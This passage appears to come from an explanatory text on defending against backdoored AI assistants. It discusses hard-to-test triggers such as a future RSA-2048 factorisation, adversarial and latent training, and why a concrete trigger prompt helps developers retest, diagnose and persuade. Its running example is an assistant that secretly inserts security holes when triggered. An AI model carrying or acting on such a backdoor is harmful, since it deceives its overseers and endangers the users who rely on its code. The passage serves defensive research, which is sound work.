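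A pseudo-input can avoid part of this problem, because a description such as "a prompt that proves the assistant is in use" doesn't require any samples. The overseer then has to work out how the model would react to such a prompt without testing it. Hubinger argued that this might be feasible because only properties the model can recognise affect its behaviour, and an overseer built from the model should recognise them too.

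Signals such as a future factorisation of RSA-2048 are a particular problem for training on estimates. A correct factor has negligible probability under any distribution the attacker can write, so even a perfect estimate would affect training too little to distinguish from noise. Matolcsi reports that the Alignment Research Center accepts this objection and expects to need a more sophisticated method, but knows of no proposed solution.

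Hubinger's penalty, a product of two terms, uses a different probability. The first term is the chance that a real prompt will contain the number's factors, which could be substantial once someone has published them. The second is close to 1 if the overseer understands what the assistant would do. The penalty could therefore be large enough to train on, but only if the adversary suspects that factoring is the signal.

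Hubinger also considered a model whose trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. At the time, nobody could supply such a proof or even show that one existed. An adversary that had to show that some input fits its description could therefore have used the factors of RSA-2048, which certainly exist, but not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a concrete bad input still adds

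A developer who has a bad prompt can run it again after training and see whether the assistant still inserts a security hole. With only a warning from the detector, the developer can't easily tell a repaired model from one that has merely learned not to set it off. The research on latent training depended on such tests. Casper and colleagues noticed that some training had strengthened the backdoors, and Sheshadri and colleagues could measure how much of each backdoor remained because they had the real triggers.

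Even imperfect examples can improve training. When Sheshadri and colleagues added the guessed triggers to latent training, the scores in the table rose by about 0.5 to 1.1 points. In ordinary training, the guesses helped considerably for two of the backdoors and hardly at all for the other two.

A bad prompt also lets the team diagnose the failure. The team can remove one library at a time from the prompt and see when the assistant starts to write secure code. If all three are necessary, the team has learned the rule and can write many more examples. The team needs the rule because, as Kaneko points out, blocking individual triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can generate new ones.

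Kaneko's analysis also shows why it helps to have the judge confirm each example. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the number of examples needed to learn a trigger's rule grows by a factor of up to about 1/(1 − 2η)². With 10% of labels wrong, the defender needs up to about 1.6 times as many examples, and with 40% wrong, up to about 25 times as many. Relying on a detector's unconfirmed warnings could therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed for a diagnosis.

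Finally, a bad prompt can persuade people who don't trust the detector. A product manager who wants to release the assistant can dismiss the detector's warning as a false alarm, and the safety team may have no way to prove otherwise. If the team has a bad prompt, the manager can run it and read the insecure code. An outside regulator can do the same without access to the detector or the model's weights.
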